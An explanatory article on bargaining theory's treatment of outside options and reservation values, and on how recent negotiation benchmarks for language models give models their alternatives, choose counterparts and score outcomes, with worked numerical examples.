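# How language models reason about outside options and reservation values in negotiation tests

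## Outside options, reservation values and what bargaining theory predicts

Researchers test how well language models negotiate by giving a model a role, such as the seller of a used machine, and having it exchange written offers with a counterpart, which may be another model, a person or a programmed simulator. To decide what would count as a good result, they use bargaining theory, a branch of economics whose modern form goes back to the mathematician John Nash's work around 1950. The theory starts from what each side would get if the two never agreed.

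A party's outside option is its fallback if the negotiation fails. Negotiation handbooks call it a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), a term Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced in *Getting to Yes* in 1981. For a seller, it might be a bid from another buyer or simply keeping the goods. The reservation value is the worst terms a party should accept, given its outside option: the highest price for a buyer, the lowest for a seller. People confuse the two because in the simplest cases they are the same number. A seller with a firm bid of 6,000 from someone else, which she can take up at no cost, has a reservation value of 6,000. If the alternative is uncertain or costly to take up, the two numbers differ.

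### Deriving a reservation value

Take a machine that is worth 12,000 to a buyer and 4,000 to its owner if the owner keeps it. Suppose the owner also has a rival bid of 9,000, but the rival has a one-in-five chance of backing out, and pursuing the rival costs 300 whether or not the sale goes through. If the rival backs out, the owner is left with the machine. Turning the present buyer away is then worth, on average,

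0.8 × 9,000 + 0.2 × 4,000 − 300 = 7,700.

The owner's reservation value is therefore 7,700, well below the rival's headline figure of 9,000. An owner who took 9,000 as the limit would refuse an offer of 8,500 and lose 800 on average.

Any cost of closing the present deal raises the owner's lowest acceptable price. If this buyer insists on 200 worth of repairs at the owner's expense, that price becomes 7,900. Dislike of risk lowers it, because the owner will accept less to avoid gambling on the rival's bid. If the owner's satisfaction grows with the square root of money (a common textbook way to represent caution), the gamble is worth about 7,530 in certain cash.

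A buyer's limit also depends on the alternative, but a better alternative lowers it. Suppose the buyer could get a refurbished machine elsewhere that is worth 10,000 to them and costs 6,000 delivered, a gain of 4,000. The first machine is worth 12,000 to the buyer, so they should pay at most 12,000 − 4,000 = 8,000 for it. The most the buyer should pay equals the machine's full value only when they have no other option. The rest of this example assumes that the buyer has no other option and that any rival bid is certain and costs nothing to accept.

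With no rival bid, the seller's limit is 4,000 and the buyer's is 12,000. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. Its width, 8,000, is the surplus, which is the total gain from a deal over the two outside options. At a price of 9,000, the seller gets 5,000 of it, a surplus share of 62.5 per cent, and the buyer gets 3,000.

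The zone can also be empty. If a rival bid 13,000, the seller's limit would be above the buyer's, and the two should part without a deal (a no-deal case). If the seller still sold to this buyer for 11,000, economists would call it an individual-rationality violation, which means agreeing to a deal worse than one's outside option.

Leverage belongs to the party that would lose less if the talks failed, because it has a better outside option or less time pressure. At a price of 8,000 with no rival bidder, failure would cost each side 4,000. If a rival bids 6,000, failure would cost the seller only 2,000, while the buyer would still lose 4,000. Bargaining theorists disagree about whether the seller can now ask for more, though most people would conclude that the seller can.

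### The Nash solution and the value of patience

Knowing the zone does not tell us which price inside it to expect. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists for years attributed the price to a vague "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought it depended on psychological traits outside the model. Nash instead assumed that both parties are fully rational and equally skilled, and asked what deal would satisfy a few reasonable conditions. No alternative deal should make one party better off without making the other worse off. Parties in identical positions should get identical results. Removing deals that nobody would have chosen should not change the outcome, and neither should changing the units used to measure each party's satisfaction.

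Only one rule meets all four conditions. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for what the parties get from a deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for what they get without one, a pair known as the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that makes the product

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

as large as possible. For the machine, with no rival bid and satisfaction measured in money, the product is (*p* − 4,000)(12,000 − *p*), where *p* is the price. It is zero at both ends of the zone and largest in the middle, at 8,000.

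When the parties divide a fixed sum *S* and both are risk-neutral, each receives its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so party 1 receives *d*₁ + ½(*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂). Adding 1,000 to a party's own disagreement payoff therefore raises the amount it receives by 500, and adding 1,000 to its counterpart's lowers that amount by 500. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) point out in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that the most common solution rules all give these two effects of one half in this setting. To allow for unequal bargaining power, a weighted version of the Nash rule gives one party a share θ of the surplus and the other 1 − θ. The two effects then differ in size, but their sizes still add up to one.

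There are no offers, refusals or clocks in Nash's rule. Ariel Rubinstein put them in with a model published in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum, for as long as they like, and each values money that arrives one round later at only a fraction δ of its present worth. A player who hears an offer compares it with what refusing would bring, namely the proposer's share in the next round, shrunk by one round of waiting. The first proposer offers exactly that much and the other accepts at once. The first proposer's share comes out as

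(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If the sum keeps 95 per cent of its value to the first proposer after each round of delay, and 90 per cent to the other player, the first proposer gets about 69 per cent of it. If the rates are swapped, the first proposer gets about 34 per cent. Going first also gives a small advantage, but this fades as the time between offers shrinks, leaving patience alone to determine the split. In a version of the model where waiting costs each player a fixed amount per round, a first proposer whose cost is even slightly lower than the other's gets the whole sum.

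Rubinstein's players agree quickly because delay hurts. They could also agree quickly because each refusal risks an outside event ending the talks for good. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed that both versions approach the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. This result gives the Nash rule a basis in a process of offers and counteroffers, but it also limits how the rule can be used, because *d*₁ and *d*₂ can no longer represent the payoffs from just any kind of failure to agree.

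### Two predictions about a rival bid

If the same seller now has a rival bid of 6,000, the conventional calculation uses that bid as the seller's disagreement payoff. The product to maximise becomes (*p* − 6,000)(12,000 − *p*), and the predicted price rises to 9,000. This is called "split the difference" because each side gets the value of its outside option plus half of what remains.

The competing prediction is "deal me out", also known as the outside-option principle. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways talks can fail. A party can choose to leave and take its best alternative, an outside event can force a breakdown, or the two parties can reach an impasse in which they refuse each other's offers forever. What the parties would get from breakdown or impasse belongs in the Nash formula because they risk those outcomes whenever they refuse an offer. Leaving is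 different because it is voluntary, and a sensible party leaves only when it would do better than by staying.

The seller with the bid of 6,000 does better by staying, because bargaining without any rival would reach 8,000. The seller would not want to carry out a threat to leave, and a buyer who understands this can ignore it, so the price stays at 8,000. If the rival bid is 9,000 instead, the seller would leave rather than take 8,000, so the buyer has to match the bid. The buyer need not offer more, because a seller who can get 9,000 elsewhere has no reason to refuse 9,000 here. On this account, an outside option sets a minimum price, and it has no effect if bargaining would reach a higher price without it.

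| Seller's best alternative | Price, split the difference | Seller's surplus share | Price, deal me out | Seller's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the machine (4,000) | 8,000 | 50% | 8,000 | 50% |
| Rival bid of 6,000 | 9,000 | 50% | 8,000 | 33% |
| Rival bid of 9,000 | 10,500 | 50% | 9,000 | 0% |

The exact condition comes from a version of Rubinstein's game in which a player who has just refused an offer may leave. If both players have the same discount factor δ, the outside option of the player who responds first has no effect unless it is worth more than δ/(1 + δ) of the sum at stake, which is just under half for patient players. In the machine example, the sum at stake is 8,000, the difference between the buyer's value for the machine and the seller's value from keeping it. A rival bid of 6,000 exceeds the seller's value from keeping the machine by a quarter of that sum,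 and a bid of 9,000 exceeds it by five eighths.

The result assumes that a party must hear one more offer before leaving, as in face-to-face haggling, so the counterpart always has a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked found that if a player can leave right after having its own offer refused, as on the telephone, the game has several equilibria (stable patterns of play). The threat "this is my final offer" is credible in only some of them. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a somewhat different bargaining model, reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, which the 1989 survey calls "worrying".

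Rival bidders usually act strategically too, which makes the prediction even less precise. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers, one who values the good at *h* and one who values it at a lower amount, *l*. Under the outside-option principle, the price is *h*/2 or *l*, whichever is higher, when the players are very patient. Abreu and Manea show that strategic reasoning alone permits any price from *h*/2 to *h*, and sometimes inefficient delay or a sale to the buyer with the lower valuation. In the machine example, the price could be anywhere from 8,000 to 12,000. To get a single price, they have to add restrictions on behaviour, such as requiring that the seller never approach one buyer hoping those talks will fail.

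Which prediction is sensible therefore depends on the rules of the test. If talks end after a fixed time and each side then collects its outside option, that option is the payoff from impasse, and there is a good case for splitting the difference. With strictly alternating offers, though, whoever makes the last one has a large advantage. If the parties can bargain indefinitely and either may leave for its outside option at any time, the case for deal me out is much better.

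A model that sells at 8,000 while holding a bid of 6,000 follows the outside-option principle, but an evaluator who expects the difference to be split will record that the model failed to use its leverage and gave away 1,000. Scoring by surplus share can also mislead, because in the table the seller's share falls from a half to nothing as the rival bid improves, even though the seller ends up with more money. Ignoring a weak outside option is sometimes correct play. Evaluators who penalise it are assuming that the difference should be split, and they should state that assumption.

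### What people do in the laboratory

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions directly with human bargainers. The conventional prediction comes from plugging outside options into the Nash formula, a habit they regarded as naive. The strategic prediction, known as "deal me out", is that an outside option is irrelevant unless a bargainer would actually take it. This prediction performed well against the conventional one, which is reasonable support for deal me out in a game built to match its assumptions but doesn't settle what happens under other rules.

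Later experiments mostly used the other kind of game, in which players receive the fallback automatically if they reach no deal, so theory predicts a full response to it. People generally respond less than predicted. Anbarci and Feltovich report that in their earlier experiment, from 2013, fallback payoffs ranged from 5 to 45 per cent of the sum at stake. Outcomes moved only about 40 per cent as much as predicted when the two players made one simultaneous demand each, and about 60 per cent as much when they could trade offers freely until a deadline.

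In the 2017 study, students at the University of Aberdeen earned their fallbacks, the amounts they would receive if bargaining failed, by coding strings of letters into numbers for five minutes at £0.15 a string. Each then bargained with another student over £10. About a quarter of the time, one of the two had a fallback of more than £5 and would have done worse with an equal split than with no deal. Students responded more strongly to bargaining position in those cases, but the response came close to the full predicted size only when they could also exchange offers freely for two minutes. Anbarci and Feltovich attribute the usually smaller response to the attraction of a 50–50 split, and leave open whether people choose it because it is fair or because it is the obvious point of agreement.

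Deal me out would also predict roughly this pattern, in which weak alternatives have little effect and strong ones have a large effect. The resemblance is suggestive at most, because the game's rules favour the other prediction and the norm of equal division explains the pattern without any strategic reasoning. The norm can even lead people to accept less than their fallback. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, which Anbarci and Feltovich review, some bargainers agreed to take half the money even though their fallback was around 80 per cent of it. They sat face to face and had to sign the agreement together, which may have made it awkward to insist on more.

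### What a negotiator has to work out

All the calculations so far assumed that both sides know both limits. In most real negotiations, each side knows only its own limit. Using an outside option well then takes several distinct skills, and a negotiator can fail at one without failing at the others.

A seller has to know its own limit and reject offers below it. Finding that limit requires no insight into the buyer, only the kind of arithmetic that turned a doubtful bid of 9,000 into a floor of 7,700. Estimating the buyer's limit is harder, because the 12,000 is private and the seller has to infer it from the offers, remarks and hesitations of someone with a reason to mislead. The seller then has to act on the gap between the two limits. A seller that correctly guesses the buyer would pay 12,000, but still accepts the first offer of 6,500, gains little from the guess.

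The final price alone rarely shows which of these went wrong, or whether anything did. Suppose again that the seller holds the rival bid of 6,000 and sells the machine for 8,000. The seller may have read the buyer correctly and followed the outside-option principle. It may have forgotten the rival bid and split the difference between 4,000 and 12,000. Or it may have remembered the bid, wrongly guessed that the buyer's limit was 10,000, and split the difference between 6,000 and 10,000. Raising the rival bid to 9,000 would reveal a seller that forgets the bid, because it would still settle at 8,000, below its outside option. An evaluator could detect a seller that misjudged the buyer only by asking for its estimate, or by revealing the buyer's true limit and seeing whether the price changes.

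## How the tests are built and scored

An evaluator who wants to distinguish between kinds of mistakes has to choose how to tell the model about its fallback, whom the model will negotiate with, and what to compute from the record of the negotiation.

The early platforms had simple designs and scoring. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, released NegotiationArena, an open-source platform, and used it to study GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Claude 2. They considered negotiation a good test because the parties can change course freely and the outcome, such as a price, can still be measured. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, object that platforms of this kind set one language model against another and report little more than how often the two agreed and who got more. Most designs from 2025 and 2026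 still use language models as counterparts, but their evaluators measure much more.

### Three ways to give a model its alternative

The simplest tests give the model a reservation value as a hard limit, such as an instruction never to sell for less than 6,000, without explaining where the number comes from. TERMS-Bench (Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark for haggling over a price, takes this approach. Its general framework allows for outside options, but the price test sets them to zero for both sides. A seller with a limit of 6,000 therefore scores the price minus 6,000 if it sells, and zero if it doesn't.

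In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) also give each model a private limit, with far more help in using it. In the prompt, they state the limit and the payoff formula, forbid any deal with a negative payoff, and require the model to follow a checking routine before each decision. They also include expert bargaining advice, such as opening aggressively and making smaller and smaller concessions.

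A model can respect a bare limit by comparing two numbers, without considering a rival bidder or whether that rival might back out. Such a limit therefore tests obedience to a number more than reasoning about alternatives. Obedience is still worth testing because the counterpart spends many rounds trying to talk the model out of it. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that breaching the limit is also a failure to follow an instruction.

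A single number also leaves out the reason for the limit, which bargaining theory needs to predict a price. A seller's limit might be 6,000 because the machine is worth 4,000 to her and another buyer has bid 6,000, or because the machine itself is worth 6,000 to her. If the buyer would pay up to 12,000, the outside-option principle predicts a price of 8,000 in the first case and 9,000 in the second. A prompt that gives only the limit is the same in both cases, so the evaluator cannot find out whether the model would treat them differently.

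Other tests state what the model will receive if the talks fail, without listing the acceptable deals. The model must then work out what each proposed deal is worth and compare, though the arithmetic is easy. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, uses this approach in a game where two sides divide a set of items they value differently, and each side has a random private BATNA. Suppose a model values a lamp at 30 points and each of four books at 10, and would get 45 points if the talks failed. It should refuse the lamp and one book, worth 40, and accept the lamp and two books, worth 50.

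Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, set the payoff from failing to agree to zero and make the valuation much harder. A seller who produces goods at 30 a unit negotiates with a buyer who resells them at 60, and the two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. For 80 units the seller needs at least 2,400. The buyer's limit is harder to calculate because its customers' demand is uncertain. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, a buyer with 80 units will sell about 76 on average, because it has leftovers when demand is below 80 and can't make up for them when demand is higher. It should therefore pay at most about 4,561. A buyer that assumed it would sell all 80 would set its limit at 4,800, and if it agreed to pay 4,700 it would lose about 139 on average.

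The models have all the formulas and instructions to refuse loss-making contracts, but Liang and Xu withhold the limits because supplying them would replace the models' own discipline with the designers'. A model that breaches a limit in this test may therefore have made an arithmetic mistake, which is a different fault from ignoring a stated limit.

The remaining way is to describe a situation and leave the model to work out its limit. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, with cases adapted from business-school negotiation courses. In one, a homeowner and a contractor negotiate the price of a job, and each side's private BATNA determines its limit. In the job-offer cases, a model has to value a package of salary, bonus, start date, location and benefits before it can compare the package with its BATNA. In a licensing case, an inventor and a firm hold different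 beliefs about whether a regulator will approve an invention, and each must weight a success bonus by the probability it assigns to approval.

Even so, Zhu and colleagues give every party an explicit BATNA and score failure at a fixed value. The uncertainty in the licensing case is about the deal, not the BATNA. None of their cases appears to require the kind of calculation a seller makes when discounting an uncertain bid of 9,000 to a limit of 7,700. *PieArena* is best seen as combining a described situation with a stated payoff. These five designs leave largely untested how well models derive a limit from an uncertain alternative.

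### Five designs

TERMS-Bench is the only one of the five with a programmed counterpart. At the start of each episode, the program draws a hidden reservation value, a hidden urgency between 0 and 1, and a hidden stance, which may be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never accepts a price beyond its own limit. Within the limit, as Zhang and colleagues specify it, the chance of acceptance rises as the offer gets better, as the deadline approaches and with the program's urgency, and it also depends on how the tested model has been conceding. The program can walk away only after a grace period, and only if the model's current offer is beyond its limit. Otherwise it makes a new offer by moving part of the way from its last offer to its limit:

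new offer = last offer + λ × (limit − last offer) + random noise.

The fraction λ is higher for an urgent or conciliatory counterpart and lower for an aggressive one. Ignoring noise, a buyer who last offered 6,000 raises the offer to 7,200 if the limit is 12,000 and λ is 0.2, or if the limit is 9,000 and λ is 0.4, so the model cannot infer the limit from a single step.

Another model, GPT-5.2, puts each committed move into words without affecting the price. Zhang and colleagues built six versions of the counterpart. In Candid and Taciturn, offers depend mainly on the counterpart's hidden type, while in Expressive and Strategic they depend more on the tested model's recent behaviour. Messages from Candid and Expressive contain useful hints about the counterpart's stance, but in Taciturn and Strategic these hints are muted. Stochastic has noisy prices and weak hints, and Adversarial bargains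 aggressively.

Each version appears in three situations: an ordinary zone of possible agreement, a zone with an unusually urgent counterpart, and an empty zone, which makes a no-deal case. With 100 episodes for each combination, every model plays 1,800 episodes, of which 600 are no-deal cases. The model buys in half of the episodes and sells in the rest, and the two sides open equally often. All the models face the same random draws. The models are Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 Plus, Kimi K2.6 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues include three trivial programs that give up 1, 10 or 30 per cent of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. They also ran eleven of the models on a variant that uses price histories of 831 Amazon products, where the zones are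 much narrower relative to the range of allowed prices.

Bergemann and colleagues have models negotiate with each other and focus on making the record unambiguous. In free conversation, a seller who mentions 8,000 may be making an offer, floating an idea or quoting the market price. The models therefore make, accept and reject offers through tool calls (commands in a fixed format that software executes) and send messages with a separate command. The seller posts a price and the buyer replies with an offer. The talks last at most ten rounds, and either side can quit.

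The items come from a catalogue of 2,332 Craigslist and Amazon listings. The software draws the seller's limit from between 60 and 90 per cent of the item's historical low price, and the buyer's from between 40 per cent of that low and slightly above the historical high. For a machine whose price has ranged from 10,000 to 14,000, the seller's limit would fall between 6,000 and 9,000 and the buyer's between 4,000 and 14,400. The buyer's limit is therefore sometimes below the seller's, which leaves no price both would accept. For the tournament, Bergemann and colleagues selected 400 items with gains from trade and 200 without. GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3-0324 each played both roles against every model, including a copy of itself. The 25 pairings each covered all 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

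In the item-division test, discounting makes a deal worth less the later it is reached, so a model that holds out for another book may lose more than the book is worth. Smithline and colleagues treat choosing a model as a move in a larger game, which they call a meta-game. They estimate how well each model does against each other model, and look for an equilibrium in which nobody would gain by switching models. This shows which models a self-interested user would pick, given what everyone else is using.

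The *PieArena* negotiations last up to six rounds of free messages, and each side gets its BATNA if there is no deal. These rules favour splitting the difference, which suits a score based on gains over the BATNA. Zhu and colleagues rank models on three cases: a job offer, the licence and the contractor's quote. In each case, every model plays each role six times against every other model. A separate job-offer case measures how much joint value two copies of a model create. *PieArena* also includes 167 sessions with business students.

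The sixth case, Site Purchase, has no possible deal. The two sides' price limits overlap, but the buyer insists on complete freedom to use the site and the seller insists on preserving its current use, so no price can satisfy both. Zhu and colleagues use the case to screen candidate models. Of 326 candidates, 232 ran reliably, and only 149 of those walked away in all six trial runs. Models also had to complete a job negotiation with terms better than both BATNAs. After practical filters and the addition of newer models, the final 13 were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Grok 3 Mini, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and ERNIE 4.5. Any later finding that these models respect their BATNAs is weaker evidence about language models in general, because the screening had removed many that did not.

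Liang and Xu chose three models from each of three companies: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B from Alibaba. The buyer privately knows whether its average demand is 80 or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. Both sides know each other's discount factors, which take four combinations between 0.4 and 0.9. In the main 2,160 negotiations, each model plays against itself. Another 1,920 pair the three companies' best models with each other, or GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, and variations on the rules and settings bring the total to 9,840. Because the models write free text alongside their formal offers, GPT-4o-mini extracts the final terms. Liang and Xu checked 300 negotiations with a model from another company, and its results matched GPT-4o-mini's on whether there was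 a deal in every case and differed on one payment.

| Study | What the model knows about its alternative | Counterpart | Scale | Main yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A price limit; failure pays zero | Programmed simulator | 13 models, 1,800 episodes each | Oracle policy |
| Bergemann and colleagues | A price limit; failure pays zero | Other models and self-play | 5 models, 15,000 negotiations | Surplus share, violations and deal rate |
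| Smithline and colleagues | A random private payoff from failure | Other models | A pool of language-model agents | Equilibrium of the meta-game |
| Zhu and colleagues | An explicit BATNA within a described case | Other models, self-play and students | 13 models, over 25,000 transcripts, 167 sessions with people | Surplus share, adjusted for role and speaking order |
| Liang and Xu | Failure pays zero; limit follows from profit formulas | Self-play and other models | 9 models, 9,840 negotiations | Bayesian equilibrium |

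### Scoring one sale

Write *b* for the buyer's limit, *s* for the seller's and *p* for the agreed price. The usual scores are then:

- seller's surplus share = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*), and buyer's surplus share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*);
- violation rate = negotiations in which a party accepts terms worse than its limit / all its negotiations;
- false-agreement rate = no-deal cases that end in a deal / all no-deal cases;
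- gap to the oracle = the oracle policy's average payoff − the model's average payoff on the same episodes.

For contracts with many terms, Zhu and colleagues compute a party's share of the surplus from payoffs, dividing its gain over its BATNA by the two parties' combined gain. They also report the combined gain as a fraction of the largest combined gain possible, because a badly designed job offer can leave some of the possible gain unclaimed by either side.

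Suppose a model is selling the machine with a limit of 6,000, and a simulated buyer has a limit of 12,000. The model asks for 11,000 and the buyer offers 6,500. The model comes down to 9,500, the buyer goes up to 7,500, and the model then asks for 8,400, which the buyer accepts. Suppose the oracle policy would have earned 3,300 above the model's limit.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
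| Seller's surplus share | (8,400 − 6,000) / (12,000 − 6,000) | 40% |
| Violation | 8,400 is above the limit of 6,000 | None |
| False agreement | The zone is not empty | Does not apply |
| Gap to the oracle | 3,300 − 2,400 | 900 (the model earned 73% of the oracle's payoff) |
| Payoff after discounting at 0.9 per offer | 0.9⁴ × 2,400 | 1,575 |
| Seller's concession rate, first step | (11,000 − 9,500) / (11,000 − 6,000) | 30% |
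| Seller's concession rate, second step | (9,500 − 8,400) / (9,500 − 6,000) | 31% |

The discounted payoff follows Liang and Xu, who count each offer as a round, so an agreement on the fifth offer comes four rounds late. The concession rate comes from Bergemann and colleagues and measures how much of the gap between its asking price and the lowest price it will accept the seller gives up at each step.

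If a seller whose limit is 13,000 sells at 11,000 to a buyer whose limit is 12,000, the seller loses 2,000, and the sale counts as both a violation and a false agreement. Yet the surplus-share formula gives the seller (11,000 − 13,000) / (12,000 − 13,000), or 200 per cent, because it divides one negative number by another. Evaluators therefore compute surplus shares only where a mutually beneficial deal exists. They also need to calculate separate deal rates for cases where such a deal exists and cases where it doesn't. In the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, a pair that agreed every time would have a perfect overall deal rate but would be wrong on all 200 items without gains from trade.

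Studies also differ in how they score failed talks when a deal was possible. Suppose one model closes ten sales out of ten and gets half the surplus each time, while a tougher model closes seven out of ten and gets 65 per cent of the surplus in each. Bergemann and colleagues average surplus shares over valid deals only, so the tougher model would lead by 65 per cent to 50. The headline score in TERMS-Bench counts a missed deal as zero, so the tougher model would trail by 45.5 per cent to 50. Zhang and colleagues also report the agreement rate and the share within deals, and the headline score is the product of the two. Their rate of critical violations is broader than the violation rate above because it includes invalid actions and offers beyond the limit that never lead to a deal.

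To find out why a model earns less than the oracle, Zhang and colleagues rerun the same episodes with extra information. In one run the model receives the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden type after each move, and in another it receives the true type. Suppose that the model selling the machine earns 2,400 on its own, 2,600 with the probabilities and 3,100 with the true type, while the oracle earns 3,300. The model then loses 200 to poor inference, 500 to the remaining uncertainty about the counterpart's type, and 200 to poor play even when it has the true type. In practice these differences are averages over many episodes, and they can be negative. Extra information sometimes makes a model play worse, and a fully informed model can beat the oracle, which is itself an approximation based on a coarse grid of possibilities.

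The oracle is the best policy against one particular program, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim it would be the best against people. Liang and Xu instead use a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other side's moves. In their game, this means the two sides agree on the first offer when the buyer opens. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that ends the talks in round two. The talks last 1.25 rounds on average. Departing from the equilibrium is not always a mistake, because a model may do better by departing from it when its counterpart isn't playing it.

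### Choosing the counterpart

When two models negotiate, the result depends on both. A seller that captures 60 per cent of the surplus may be skilful, or it may have met a weak buyer. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, found that stronger models took more from weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues' main argument against using models as counterparts is that nobody knows the counterpart's preferences or how it chooses its moves, so an evaluator cannot trace a bad result to a particular failure of the tested model.

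A round-robin tournament solves part of the problem by giving every model the same set of opponents. Zhu and colleagues go further and estimate a skill score θ for each model from all the results together. Their statistical model predicts the average share of the party in the first role as

1 / (1 + e^−η), where η = θ₁ − θ₂ + speaking-order effect + role effect.

With no advantage from role or order, a skill difference of 0.2 predicts a share of about 55 per cent. Correcting for role and order prevents a model from scoring well merely because it had the easier role. But a single skill score per model cannot show that a negotiator does well against soft opponents and badly against hard ones, and the scores do not explain why a model lost.

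Self-play pits a model against a copy of itself, so it can't measure which of two models bargains better. The two shares in each deal add up to one, which means a model's average share over both roles is always a half. Self-play can still measure whether the model does better as a buyer or as a seller, and how much value the two copies create or waste. To compare bargaining ability, Liang and Xu also pair different models. They prefer models to people as counterparts because people adapt to the machine they are facing and react to the interface.

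Evaluators can attribute a breached limit to one party more easily than they can attribute surplus, whatever the counterpart, because they know both parties' limits and the price. Bergemann and colleagues count both a model's own breaches and those of its opponents, to see whether some models tend to push others into bad deals. Attribution is even simpler with a simulated counterpart. The one in TERMS-Bench never goes beyond its own limit, so when no price satisfies both limits, any deal must breach the tested model's limit.

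The main advantage of a simulator is that an evaluator can present the same buyer, with the same limit and random draws, to 13 models in turn, then change only the buyer's urgency or tone. The drawback is that the opponent is artificial. In TERMS-Bench, it follows rules that take account of the tested model's prices and pace of concessions but not its arguments, so a model gains nothing by mentioning a rival bidder, whether truthfully or as a bluff. Human negotiators often use a good alternative by telling the other side about it, and this test cannot measure that.

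People respond to arguments, and only tests with people can show how models fare against them. But people also vary, learn and get tired, and no one can come fresh to the same negotiation 13 times, so samples stay small. Zhu and colleagues collected 144 sessions between students and GPT-5, and 23 between pairs of students. In the 89 GPT-5 sessions about the sale of a small property, the student was always the seller and GPT-5 always the buyer, so any difference between their shares reflects both skill and the advantages of the role. In the other 55, about a job offer, the researchers assigned the roles at random.

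## Using one's own alternative to accept, refuse or walk away

A negotiator who has just heard an offer can accept it, refuse it and keep talking, or leave and take the outside option. The choice depends on what the offer is worth to the negotiator (*x*), what the outside option is worth (*d*), what further bargaining will bring on average (*V*), and the fraction of that value that survives another round of delay (δ). *V* includes the chance that the talks fail later and the negotiator ends up with the outside option after all. The rule is then:

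- accept if *x* is at least as large as both *d* and δ*V*;
- leave if *d* is larger than both *x* and δ*V*;
- otherwise refuse and make a counteroffer.

Suppose the buyer offers 6,500 to the seller of the machine, who again has a guaranteed rival bid of 6,000. The seller thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the buyer will go up to 8,000 in the next round, and a 20 per cent chance that the talks will collapse and leave only the rival's bid. Further bargaining is then worth 0.8 × 8,000 + 0.2 × 6,000 = 7,600 on average. If a round of delay reduces that value by 5 per cent, bargaining is worth 7,220 today, and the seller should make a counteroffer. If delay reduces it by 20 per cent, bargaining is worth 6,080, and the seller should take the 6,500.

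If the buyer had offered 5,500, the seller should have refused at either rate of delay. But it shouldn't have left, because both 7,220 and 6,080 are more than the rival's 6,000. A negotiator can refuse a bad offer just by valuing it and comparing it with the outside option, but to leave, it also has to judge that the counterpart will never offer anything worth waiting for. The published tests measure the ability to refuse bad offers much better than the ability to judge when to leave.

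### Valuing the offer

In one transcript from the item-division game of Smithline and colleagues, a model with an outside option worth 201 points considers a deal that would give it items worth 7. It counts the wrong items as its own, computes a total of 495 and accepts, which leaves it with 194 fewer points than its outside option. Accepting would have been right if the deal had been worth 495, so the model's only error was in valuing the deal.

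Smithline and colleagues also tested agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, against a rigid opponent that offered them a single low-value item. The agents accepted deals below their BATNA in about half of turns with two versions of the prompt, and in about a quarter with a third version. Even at the lower rate, if the risk were independent each turn, an agent would refuse four such offers in a row only about a third of the time. This was an unusually severe test, because the agents never saw an offer they should have accepted.

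Valuing a contract takes more work in Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, where no deal is better than any contract with an expected loss. In self-play, the baseline models, each the weakest of its company's three models, agreed to a contract that lost one side money in 19.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the mid-tier models and 0.0 per cent for the flagships.

The baseline average combines very different rates, including 36.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and only 2.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only two of the nine models that are not reasoning models, meaning models that work through a problem before they answer. They are also the two oldest, so Liang and Xu do not claim that reasoning alone explains the gap.

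In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. In the other 29, the seller had accepted less than its costs. Only the buyer's calculation involves uncertain demand.

Buyers with low demand made the mistake 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for buyers with high demand. Liang and Xu attribute this to thinner margins, but the sellers' opening offers may also have contributed. Sellers who moved first proposed about 60 units on average, the midpoint between the two possible demand levels of 80 and 40. If such a seller asked 45 a unit, or 2,700 in all, a high-demand buyer would sell nearly all 60 units at the retail price of 60 and make about 895. A low-demand buyer would sell only about 40 units, take in about 2,395 and lose about 305. If that buyer estimated its revenue by multiplying all 60 units by the retail price,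 it would expect a profit of 900.

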